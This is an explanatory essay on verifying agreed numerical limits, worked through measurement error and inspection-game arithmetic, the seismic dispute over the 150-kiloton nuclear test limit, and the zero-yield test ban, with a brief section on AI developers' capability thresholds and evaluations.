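# Verifying agreed limits when the measurement is disputed: nuclear tests, car emissions, factory audits and AI safety commitments

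## What it takes to check a numerical limit

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. This is easy when the agreement sets a number and everyone trusts the same instrument to measure it, as with the weight of a sack of flour. Many agreements set the number before the parties have settled how to measure it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, although each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from how much the ground shook. European car makers promised lower emissions, but these were measured in a laboratory rather than on the road. Since 2023 developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to add protections to their models, or to halt work on them, when the models reach stated levels of ability, but the tests for those abilities are new.

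Each of these agreements sets a threshold, a level of some quantity or ability at which an obligation begins or a violation occurs. For example, if an airline ticket allows a 23-kilogram suitcase and the passenger's weighs 24, the passenger has crossed a threshold and owes a fee.

### Measurement, interpretation and access

Disputes about a numerical limit tend to mix three separate questions: how large the quantity is (measurement), what the words of the agreement require (interpretation), and who may inspect what, and when (access). When an airline checks a bag against its weight limit, the scale may be faulty, the ticket may not make clear whether a coat strapped to the outside counts, and the passenger may refuse to put the bag on the scale. A more accurate scale would solve only the first of these problems.

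*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to decide whether an item meets a limit. It applies only to the simplest cases, where the item has a single measurable property with an "essentially unique true value". One of its examples is a sample of industrial waste water that may contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per liter. Often, though, inspectors can't directly measure the quantity that matters, so they measure a different quantity, called a proxy, in its place. A parent who feels a child's forehead is using warm skin as a proxy for fever.

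Even a good measurement has to be interpreted. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes verification as "political as well as technical". Someone has to decide how much risk of an undetected breach is acceptable and which breaches are serious, and people who disagree about a treaty's worth will disagree about those decisions too.

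Access determines whose word others must rely on. Under self-reporting, the party bound by the limit measures its own conduct and reports the result. Under third-party verification, someone else checks the measurement or the claim of compliance. Figures that no outsider can check are less valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of test data but not for independent checks of it, and that many experts questioned its value for that reason.

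### Error and the alarm level

Measurements can be wrong because of bias or random error. Bias shifts every measurement in the same direction, as when a bathroom scale that shows two kilograms when empty adds two kilograms to everyone's weight. Random error scatters measurements up and down unpredictably. For example, several thermometers around a town may give slightly different temperatures on the same afternoon. Averaging many measurements reduces random error. A party that knows the inspector's instrument reads low can exploit that bias to cheat, but it can't rely on random error, which is as likely to expose cheating as to hide it.

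A measurement can lead to a wrong verdict in two ways. It can give a false alarm, showing a violation where there was none, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. It can also miss a violation, as when a breath test passes a drunk driver.

Making one of these mistakes rarer makes the other more common, as an invented example shows. The limit is 100 units. The instrument has no bias, and 95 readings in 100 fall between half the true value and double it. The errors are log-normal, meaning the logarithm of the reading follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true value, so a reading of double the true value is as likely as a reading of half. The inspector does not want to accuse anyone over a slight excess, so he sets the alarm at 150.

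A bell curve has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the center, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2 ÷ 1.96, or about 0.354. A party exactly at the limit is compliant, but it sets off the alarm if the reading is at least 1.5 times too high. Since ln 1.5 is 0.405, this takes an error of about 1.15 standard deviations. About 13% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the false alarm rate is 13% per reading. Over ten independent readings, the chance of no alarm is 0.874¹⁰, or 0.26, so the party has a 74% chance of setting off the alarm at least once. The Office of Technology Assessment did the same calculation for nuclear tests and found that, with a factor of 2, twenty explosions exactly at the limit give a 92% chance that at least one reads 1.5 times the limit or more.

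A violator at 150 units, the alarm level, has a 50% chance of escaping detection on a single reading. Taking ten readings will almost certainly catch it, because all ten would stay below the alarm only about once in a thousand runs. But an inspector who acts if any of the ten readings is high will also act against 74% of compliant parties operating at the limit, so an alarm is then weak evidence of a violation. A compliant party can protect itself by staying well under the limit. At 50 units, it would trigger the alarm about once in a thousand readings.

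Suppose a better instrument reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3. The standard deviation falls to 0.262 ÷ 1.96, or 0.134. A reading 1.5 times the true value is now about three standard deviations out, so the false alarm rate drops to about 0.1% per reading. The violator at 150 still escapes half the time, because 150 is the alarm level. To catch more such violators, the inspector has to lower the alarm level, and the better instrument lets him do so while keeping the false alarm rate tolerable.

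| Alarm set at | False alarm, party at 100 (factor of 2) | Missed violation, party at 150 (factor of 2) | False alarm, party at 100 (factor of 1.3) | Missed violation, party at 150 (factor of 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 130 | 23% | 34% | 2.5% | 14% |
| 150 | 13% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 79% | under 0.01% | 98% |

From top to bottom in each pair of columns, one mistake becomes rarer and the other more common. The right row depends on how much harm a wrong accusation does compared with an undetected breach. Statistics alone can't settle that, so OIML treats the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions". It calls the gap between the legal limit and the alarm level a guard band. Traffic police use one when they write no tickets below 65 miles per hour on a road with a limit of 55. The alarm level can also be set below the legal limit. A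 water authority that considers undetected mercury pollution worse than a wrong accusation could act at 7 nanograms per liter where the law allows 10.

Averaging helps a lot if the party stays at the same level throughout. If ten readings are each uncertain by a factor of 2, their average on the logarithmic scale is uncertain by a factor of about 1.25. With the alarm set at an average of 125, a party at the limit triggers it about 2% of the time and a violator at 150 goes undetected about 5% of the time, which is far better than any rule based on one reading from the same instrument. However, averaging does not remove bias. If the instrument reads 30% too high, the same rule wrongly flags a party at the limit 64% of the time, and more readings only make the wrong result look more certain. The OIML guide assumes that its users have already corrected for every significant bias they recognize,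 but rivals in a dispute may not agree on the size of that correction.

### Costly checks and inspection games

The calculations above assume that someone takes the readings. Checks require money, staff and goodwill, so inspectors ration them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example from audits of companies that hold personal data.

If an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, the chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three yearly audits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Between audits, only the company checks its controls. When checks are this limited, verification depends mostly on the bound party's own report, and an outside auditor may not change that much if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

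The theory of inspection games is the branch of mathematics that studies how often people will cheat and how often an inspector should check. It began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to accounting and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). In the simplest version, described in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a bus passenger can pay the fare or dodge it, and an inspector can check tickets or stay away. If the inspector never checked, everyone would dodge the fare. If everyone paid, checking would be a waste of money, but once the inspector stopped, passengers would start dodging again.

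When checks are costly and penalties small, the only stable outcome is a mixture of some cheating and some checking, in which neither side can do better by changing its own behavior alone. Suppose the fare is 3 euros, the fine 60 euros and the cost of a check 1.50 euros. Paying and dodging cost a passenger the same on average when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare, so the inspector checks 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, of passengers. Checking breaks even for the inspector when the expected fine equals the cost of a check, so 1.50 ÷ 60, or 2.5%, of passengers dodge. If the fine is only 6 euros, the inspector has to check half the passengers, and a quarter of all passengers dodge.

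In the model, ticket inspectors break even, but Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors there brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognize the inspectors, and that the checks took too little account of when and how often people traveled.

Larger penalties may also deter less than expected. In the ticket example, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine gives him more reason to check. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out a version in which the inspector's reward is separate from the offender's punishment. In that version, the rate of violation equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward, and a harsher punishment reduces only the rate of inspection. In laboratory experiments reviewed in *AI Alignment via Incentives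 and Correction* (2026), inspectors did check less when punishments rose, but offenders responded to punishment more than the theory predicts.

For treaties, where the inspector wants compliance rather than revenue, Avenhaus leaves out the cost of checks and asks what would deter a state. If a state would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from a detected one, the chance of detection must exceed one half. If it would gain four times as much, the chance must exceed 80%. False alarms complicate this because they hurt both sides. If the state were certain to comply, checking could produce nothing but an occasional false alarm, so the inspector would rather not check, and the state would then have a reason to cheat. In the model, the inspector solves this by committing to always check and credibly announcing beforehand an alarm level strict enough to make cheating unprofitable.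 Compliance then becomes stable, although some false alarms remain.

### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers set out their limits in frontier safety frameworks, published documents that state which abilities of the most capable ("frontier") models they treat as dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks as of December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are described levels of AI ability at which the framework requires added safeguards or a halt. A September 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explained the logic as an if-then commitment: if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer must first make sure that users cannot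 easily get that help from it. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run evaluations, which are tests or studies of what a model can do or tends to do. These usually rely on a proxy, such as a set of biology questions, because developers cannot let a novice build the weapon. They can also be biased towards low results, because a test may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to guard against that. Most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons, and two careful readers of the same test results could disagree about what counts as "significantly".

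## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, 1974 to 1990

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbids the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, but the US Senate did not approve it until September 1990. Both governments said throughout that they were keeping to the limit, though for much of that time the United States also said that the Soviet Union was probably exceeding it.

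### How the limit got its number

US officials discussed several possible limits before the Moscow summit, focusing mostly on how each would affect American weapons. When considering a threshold, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked his staff how it would affect the warhead for Trident, a new submarine-launched missile. Lodal and Sonnefeldt replied with options in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* (1974). The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a treaty that left room to modernize US nuclear forces. They suggested a seismic magnitude limit of 5.8 and a quota of five tests a year, according to NonPro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023).

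Kissinger wrote in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974) that the official US position was a limit of at least 100 kilotons. He also passed on Nixon's order to plan a program that would finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976. The Soviet negotiators left the number to the two leaders. One of the negotiators recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he had expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons, and that a limit high enough for a one-megaton test would have been hard to justify to other countries.

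The final figure emerged overnight. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviets had answered, Kissinger raised the American offer because he had learned from Washington that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150.

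Seismic stations outside the testing country could easily monitor any of these three limits, so ease of verification was not a reason to prefer 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States most likely chose that limit because it interfered least with the US weapons program. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, and testing at the alternative site, on an Alaskan island, raised political and environmental objections. The Soviet Union could still use Novaya Zemlya, an isolated Arctic island where US officials thought it had set off underground explosions of up to about 3,000 kilotons.

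The treaty did not take effect until April 1976. Before then, the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later told the Senate that these tests had provided enough data to certify a new bomb and the warheads for two new missiles, the MX and Trident II. His laboratory assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

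The two governments used the interval to negotiate a companion treaty. Both had set off nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and the Soviet Union used more than 100 for work such as digging canals and creating underground gas storage. Without a matching limit, either side could have tested a large weapon and claimed it was for civil engineering. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States could not ratify the first treaty without some assurance about peaceful explosions. Gromyko answered that the first treaty would not come into force without an agreement on them either. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which Gerald Ford and Brezhnev signed in May 1976, applied the 150-kiloton limit to single peaceful explosions and allowed 1,500 kilotons in total for a group set off together.

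### The allowance for accidents

Designers cannot predict the yield of a new device exactly, so a test expected to yield 145 kilotons may accidentally exceed the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet side raised this problem during the negotiations, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the parties agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. People came to call this the "whoops" clause.

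The clause made compliance harder to judge from outside. A seismometer records how large an explosion was, but not how large it was meant to be. If a test came out at 165 kilotons, only the country that carried it out would know whether the excess was an accident. Whether an excess counts as "slight" is also a matter of judgment.

According to the State Department's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, the United States decided to test at design yields up to 150 kilotons and to draw no distinction between design yield and actual yield. This left little room for error, because about half of all devices designed for exactly 150 kilotons would exceed that yield unless designers tended to overestimate.

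### From ground motion to kilotons

Neither side could visit the other's test sites, so each estimated the other's yields from seismic waves. Stations around the world easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but its yield is harder to determine. Seismologists measure the strength of the waves as a magnitude, then convert the magnitude into a yield.

In the 1970s they relied on P waves, which reach a station first. P waves travel through the body of the Earth by compressing the rock, much as sound travels through air. The formula for their magnitude is:

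magnitude = log₁₀(A ÷ T) + C

A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometers, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and C corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. If the ground moves 100 nanometers, a cycle lasts one second and the distance correction is 4, the magnitude is 2 + 4, or 6. Doubling the size of the waves adds 0.3 to the magnitude, and making them ten times as large adds 1.

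A reading from a single station can be misleading because the rock beneath the station may strengthen or weaken the seismic waves. The 1988 report of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) puts the standard deviation of single-station magnitudes at 0.3–0.4. Correcting for each station's known peculiarities reduces it to 0.1–0.15, and seismologists then average the results from many stations.

The second step uses a formula of this form:

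magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield) + bias correction

Seismologists find the constants a and b by comparing the magnitudes of past explosions with their known yields. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept its constants secret.

The bias correction accounts for differences in geology. Beneath Nevada, the upper mantle (the layer under the Earth's crust) is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The French site in the Sahara has similar rock. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude there. Without the correction, the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield of explosions in Kazakhstan.

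The United States had seen this error at one of its own sites. In 1965 it set off the LONGSHOT explosion on the Alaskan island, which does not have hot mantle beneath it as Nevada does, and announced a yield of 80 kilotons. When seismologists put the explosion's P-wave magnitude into the Nevada formula, they got 300 kilotons.

To estimate the bias for the Soviet site, seismologists compared P waves with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, and Lg waves, which stay trapped in the crust. Both mostly avoid the mantle. For explosions that produced equally strong Rayleigh and Lg waves, P-wave magnitudes were about 0.3 to 0.4 higher at the Soviet sites than in Nevada. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 in calculations that OTA published.

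The effect of such a correction on the yield depends on the slope b. The US slope for P waves was secret, but OTA gives this formula for Lg waves in Nevada:

magnitude = 3.943 + 1.124 × log₁₀(yield) − 0.0829 × (log₁₀(yield))²

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.0. At that yield, the slope of magnitude against log yield is 1.124 − 2 × 0.0829 × 2.176, or 0.763. If P waves have a similar slope, an error of 0.35 in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.763), or about 2.9.

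| Uncorrected bias in magnitude | Yield overestimated by a factor of | Estimate for a true yield of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.16 | 174 |
| 0.10 | 1.35 | 203 |
| 0.175 | 1.70 | 254 |
| 0.35 | 2.88 | 431 |

An error of 0.35 in a magnitude of 6 is enough to make a legal test appear to have almost three times the permitted yield. LONGSHOT fits this pattern, as its overestimate corresponds to a bias of 0.44 with the same slope.

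The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had suggested a limit on magnitude, which would have avoided the conversion into kilotons. By the same calculation, however, an explosion of magnitude 5.8 in Kazakhstan would have had only about a third of the yield of one of the same magnitude in Nevada, so a single magnitude limit for both countries would have restricted the Soviet Union far more.

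### Why the correction stayed uncertain

The negotiators had expected this difficulty. The original protocol confined tests to designated sites and provided for an exchange of data upon ratification, including the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. With those figures, each side could have calibrated the other's sites by fitting the formula to explosions of known yield there instead of guessing the bias from geology.

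But the Senate did not consent to ratification, partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. Without ratification, the United States did not get the data that could have reduced this doubt. The two countries exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect.

An earlier exchange of unchecked figures might not have settled the argument. The treaties also faced obstacles besides the Senate's doubts. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests and withdrew both treaties from the Senate. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators, so just over one third can block it. Supporters of a complete ban feared that such a minority would demand conditions that ruled out the ban.

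### The charge of "likely" violations

The Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons soon after the treaty took effect. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claim. In 1977 the office's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the office's estimates needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields.

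If the true bias was 0.35, correcting for half of it left an error of 0.175. With the slope calculated above, a Soviet test of 88 kilotons would then have appeared to be at the 150-kiloton limit. Preferring false alarms to missed violations is a legitimate policy, but the panel built that preference into the measurement, so officials could easily mistake the resulting figures for the best estimates.

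The US government later increased the correction several times on the advice of scientific panels, but still repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990. The evidence was that several Soviet tests had P-wave magnitudes significantly higher than those of American tests at 150 kilotons, and that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years.

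Seismologists answered the first argument by applying the larger correction, 0.35. With it, Sykes and his colleagues estimated from P waves that the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 had yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding surface waves lowered the average to 150. This second average is weaker support than it may seem, because only two of the six explosions had surface-wave measurements and the researchers had chosen 0.35 to make the P waves agree with the surface waves. The result is also very sensitive to the correction. With 0.25, the P-wave average would have been about 206 kilotons, assuming the slope above.

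A stronger reply is to consider all the tests together. With a correction somewhat below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and so did about as many American tests when estimated the same way. Random error alone would produce this result if both countries tested up to the limit. According to the *Executive Summary* of OTA's report, all the estimates fell within the 90% range expected if every test complied. Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union, also concluded from extensive statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

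The explosions in Kazakhstan may have grown for other reasons. The Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, and yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. OTA adds that a country that had cheated in Kazakhstan would have been unlikely to offer to let American scientists calibrate the site, as the Soviet Union did in 1987, because calibration would have corrected the estimates for past tests as well as future ones.

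Some officials made the uncertainty sound worse than it was. They usually gave the uncertainty of seismic estimates as a factor of 2, at the 95% level. Robert Barker, who led the US negotiators, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. OTA calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion would be estimated at 150 or less under one time in 40, and that three such explosions in a row would all be estimated that low about one time in 64,000. The officials' way of stating the uncertainty could give the false impression that the Soviet Union could routinely test at twice the limit without being caught.

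In June 1988 members of Congress asked William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, why the administration considered Soviet violations likely. His answer treated the inability to verify compliance as evidence of violation. He said that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt and that the United States could not yet do so, which was "why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty."

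### A cable beside the bomb

Ronald Reagan was dissatisfied with seismic estimates and called for new verification terms based on measurements at the test site. His administration proposed using a method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments) for all tests above 50 kilotons. A crew drills a second hole parallel to the one that holds the nuclear device, about 10 to 15 meters away, and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Electrical pulses sent down the cable measure the length that remains from moment to moment, which gives the speed of the shock wave. The wave travels faster in larger explosions, so analysts can estimate the yield from its speed and the properties of the rock.

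The administration said in 1986 that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. It based this claim on four experiments in Nevada in which the cable was placed in its own hole. The claim applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock in which the United States had already tested. Van der Vink and Paine point out that officials often left out the condition about rock when they compared CORRTEX with seismology.

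CORRTEX has its own sources of error. For an explosion near 150 kilotons at a depth of about 700 meters, a one-meter error in the distance between the device and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which time window of data analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American explosion in granite, estimates averaged 110 kilotons with a 4.5-millisecond window and 60 kilotons when analysts narrowed it to 3.7 milliseconds. They needed experience with that rock and that size of explosion to know which window to choose.

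The method was also intrusive. Each test required a second deep hole and a foreign crew on site for about ten weeks beforehand. The crew had to examine the outside of the canister holding the device, and the host country had to limit the canister's size so that it did not distort the shock wave. The cable also picks up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which can reveal how the weapon works, so engineers had to design the recording equipment so that it did not record this pulse. The US weapons laboratories and the Department of Energy considered the restrictions manageable for the tests they planned over the next several years. OTA suggested that limiting CORRTEX to larger tests would reduce the cost and the intrusion.

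Seismologists thought they could estimate yields just as well from a distance. P waves, surface waves and Lg waves have largely independent random errors, so combining them improves the estimate. Combining three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. In Nevada, the uncertainty was a factor of 1.45 for P waves alone, 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for a measure based on surface waves, and a weighted average of the three reduced it to 1.33. Averaging would not remove the geological bias, so the Soviet site still needed calibration.

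| Method | Uncertainty factor | 95% range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| P waves, Soviet site, as officials usually stated it | 2 | 75–300 |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site, no calibration | 1.5–1.6 | 94–240 (at 1.6) |
| Combined seismic methods, Soviet site, calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Analysis of radioactive material from the explosion | 1.1 | 136–165 |

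The last method is the most accurate, but it requires access to the site and may reveal details of the weapon's design. OTA concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. It suggested that CORRTEX could be used to measure the yields of a few calibration explosions, after which foreign crews would not need to attend tests.

Later evidence, though limited, supported this view. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3.

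### The joint experiment and ratification

Formal negotiations on test limits opened in Geneva in November 1987. The following year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists independently measure the yield of an explosion at its test site.

Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure a US explosion with CORRTEX. According to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite, the readings were around 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'" and added that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

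With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with any true yield from about 125 to 212 kilotons, so the readings did not show that the United States had cheated or that CORRTEX had failed. But US officials were now asking others to accept that a compliant test could produce a reading above the limit, as seismologists had been saying about the Soviet tests.

In February 1990, President George H. W. Bush's administration issued its first report on Soviet compliance. It no longer called violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit, which left open the possibility that the old estimates were wrong. The administration also completed the new protocols. These allow on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and both seismic monitoring and measurements like CORRTEX above 50 kilotons,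 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The parties also exchange data on the boundaries and geology of their test sites.

The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the threshold treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the new protocol never applied to a Soviet test. Between April 1976 and ratification, the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. Neither country had ratified the limit during that time, but international law still obliged both to respect the treaty's purpose because neither had announced that it would not ratify.

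### Why ratification took so long

The official explanation is that measurement was not good enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008), the Reagan administration rejected the two treaties because of concerns about verification and negotiated new protocols to address them. Some people outside the government shared the concern. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, described remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification. Defense officials argued that the errors also mattered militarily. By then, most Soviet long-range missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so an undetected test at 300 to 450 kilotons could have been useful to their designers.

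The Nixon and Ford administrations knew about the same uncertainty and accepted it. They reasoned that repeated tests above the limit would be detected, and that a single undetected test would bring little military advantage. They used a 90% range, so under today's 95% convention the uncertainty they accepted was even larger, a factor of about 2.5. In the 1980s the government adopted a new standard, a factor of 1.3. OTA notes that many people believed officials had chosen this figure only because it matched the accuracy they claimed for CORRTEX.

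Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep developing weapons and used doubts about verifying the threshold treaty mostly as a pretext to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX suited that purpose because it works only at a site prepared in advance and so can't detect a secret test. Years spent on it would do nothing to make a complete ban verifiable. Neither writer was a neutral observer, since Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

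Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Defense Department. He wrote in 1988 that officials who hoped to slow further limits on testing regarded the shortcomings of CORRTEX as virtues. The administration also turned down chances to improve seismic measurement. In 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the plan while criticizing seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory. Later the government refused to release the yields of six Soviet explosions that could have tested the seismic method, although a Soviet official said his side had agreed to publication.

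The Soviet Union's reasons for accepting CORRTEX are less clear. A foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow did not want to offend the Reagan and Bush administrations while it was seeking agreements on strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces. Soviet weapons scientists may also have welcomed a distraction from a complete test ban.

The pretext argument is persuasive for the 1980s, when the administration had an easier way to resolve its doubts and declined to use it. It explains less about the 1970s. The review panel chose its half-sized correction in 1977 under President Carter, who wanted to end testing altogether. His government also abandoned its plan for a seismic station in the Soviet Union after the Soviets had accepted it, because the invasion of Afghanistan had led to controls on exporting the equipment.

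## The ban on any nuclear yield and the tests too small to see

Seismic stations easily detected explosions near 150 kilotons, so the dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was mostly about their size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of every size, including some too small for any distant instrument to detect. Governments now argue about whether an explosion happened at all. The United States accused Russia of secret tests in 2019 and China in 2026, and the public evidence does not settle either case.

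### What counts as zero

Each party promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. For years the negotiators discussed allowing tests at some low level. They then accepted the American position that the treaty should allow none, according to a State Department account quoted in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019). This reading, known as the zero-yield standard, rests on public statements rather than the treaty's text. China's chief negotiator said in March 1996 that the ban would have no threshold. His American counterpart, Stephen Ledogar, told the Senate under oath in 1999 that Russia and the other recognized nuclear states had committed to the same standard.

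A zero-yield experiment can still release some nuclear energy. In fission, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons that can split further nuclei. The chain reaction is supercritical if it grows exponentially and subcritical if it dies out. The State Department says the treaty bans any explosion with a "self-sustaining, supercritical fission chain reaction", which leaves subcritical experiments legal.

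The United States carries out subcritical experiments underground in Nevada to check how plutonium behaves when explosives compress it. In *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield*, De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel (2023) calculate that a planned experiment would split about 10 billion nuclei. Splitting them would release 0.3 joules, roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple 30 centimeters.

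Hydronuclear tests produce a very small nuclear yield, which makes them illegal under the zero-yield standard. The United States conducted some during a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, to make sure that a warhead would not produce a nuclear explosion if, for example, a bullet set off its chemical explosive. It kept the fission energy below that of a pound of TNT. The Soviet Union did similar tests inside steel vessels that could contain a combined chemical and nuclear energy release equivalent to 50 kilograms of TNT. From a distance, a legal and an illegal experiment of this kind can look the same, because the chemical explosive may release most of the energy in both.

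### How small an explosion the stations can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. Of the 337 planned facilities, 307 are certified. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. In a statement on 6 February 2026, CTBTO (2026) put the network's detection limit at about 500 tons of TNT, or 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. De Troullioud de Lanversin and his colleagues give a smaller figure of about 100 tons, based on a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences.

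Stations can detect smaller explosions near former test sites, where seismologists can compare a faint signal with recordings of earlier explosions. In 2020, two experts at the Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that such comparisons could reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

| Explosion or limit | Energy, in TNT |
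|---|---|
| Planned US subcritical experiment | about 0.1 milligrams |
| US hydronuclear tests, 1958–1961 | under 0.5 kilograms |
| Detection near a known test site, at best | a few tons or less |
| Detection worldwide, 2012 estimate | about 100 tons |
| Detection worldwide, CTBTO in 2026 | about 500 tons |
| Limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 150,000 tons |

The largest of those hydronuclear tests would have had to be about a million times more powerful to reach the CTBTO's limit.

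More sensitive methods also detect more harmless events. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's recordings from a wide region around Lop Nur, China's former test site, for signals resembling those from 76 earlier events. The CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed one event in that period, and his automatic search found 30. Twenty of them fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggested that most came from mining and other industry. At ten events a day, anyone who treated every faint tremor as suspicious would have to explain more than 3,000 a year.

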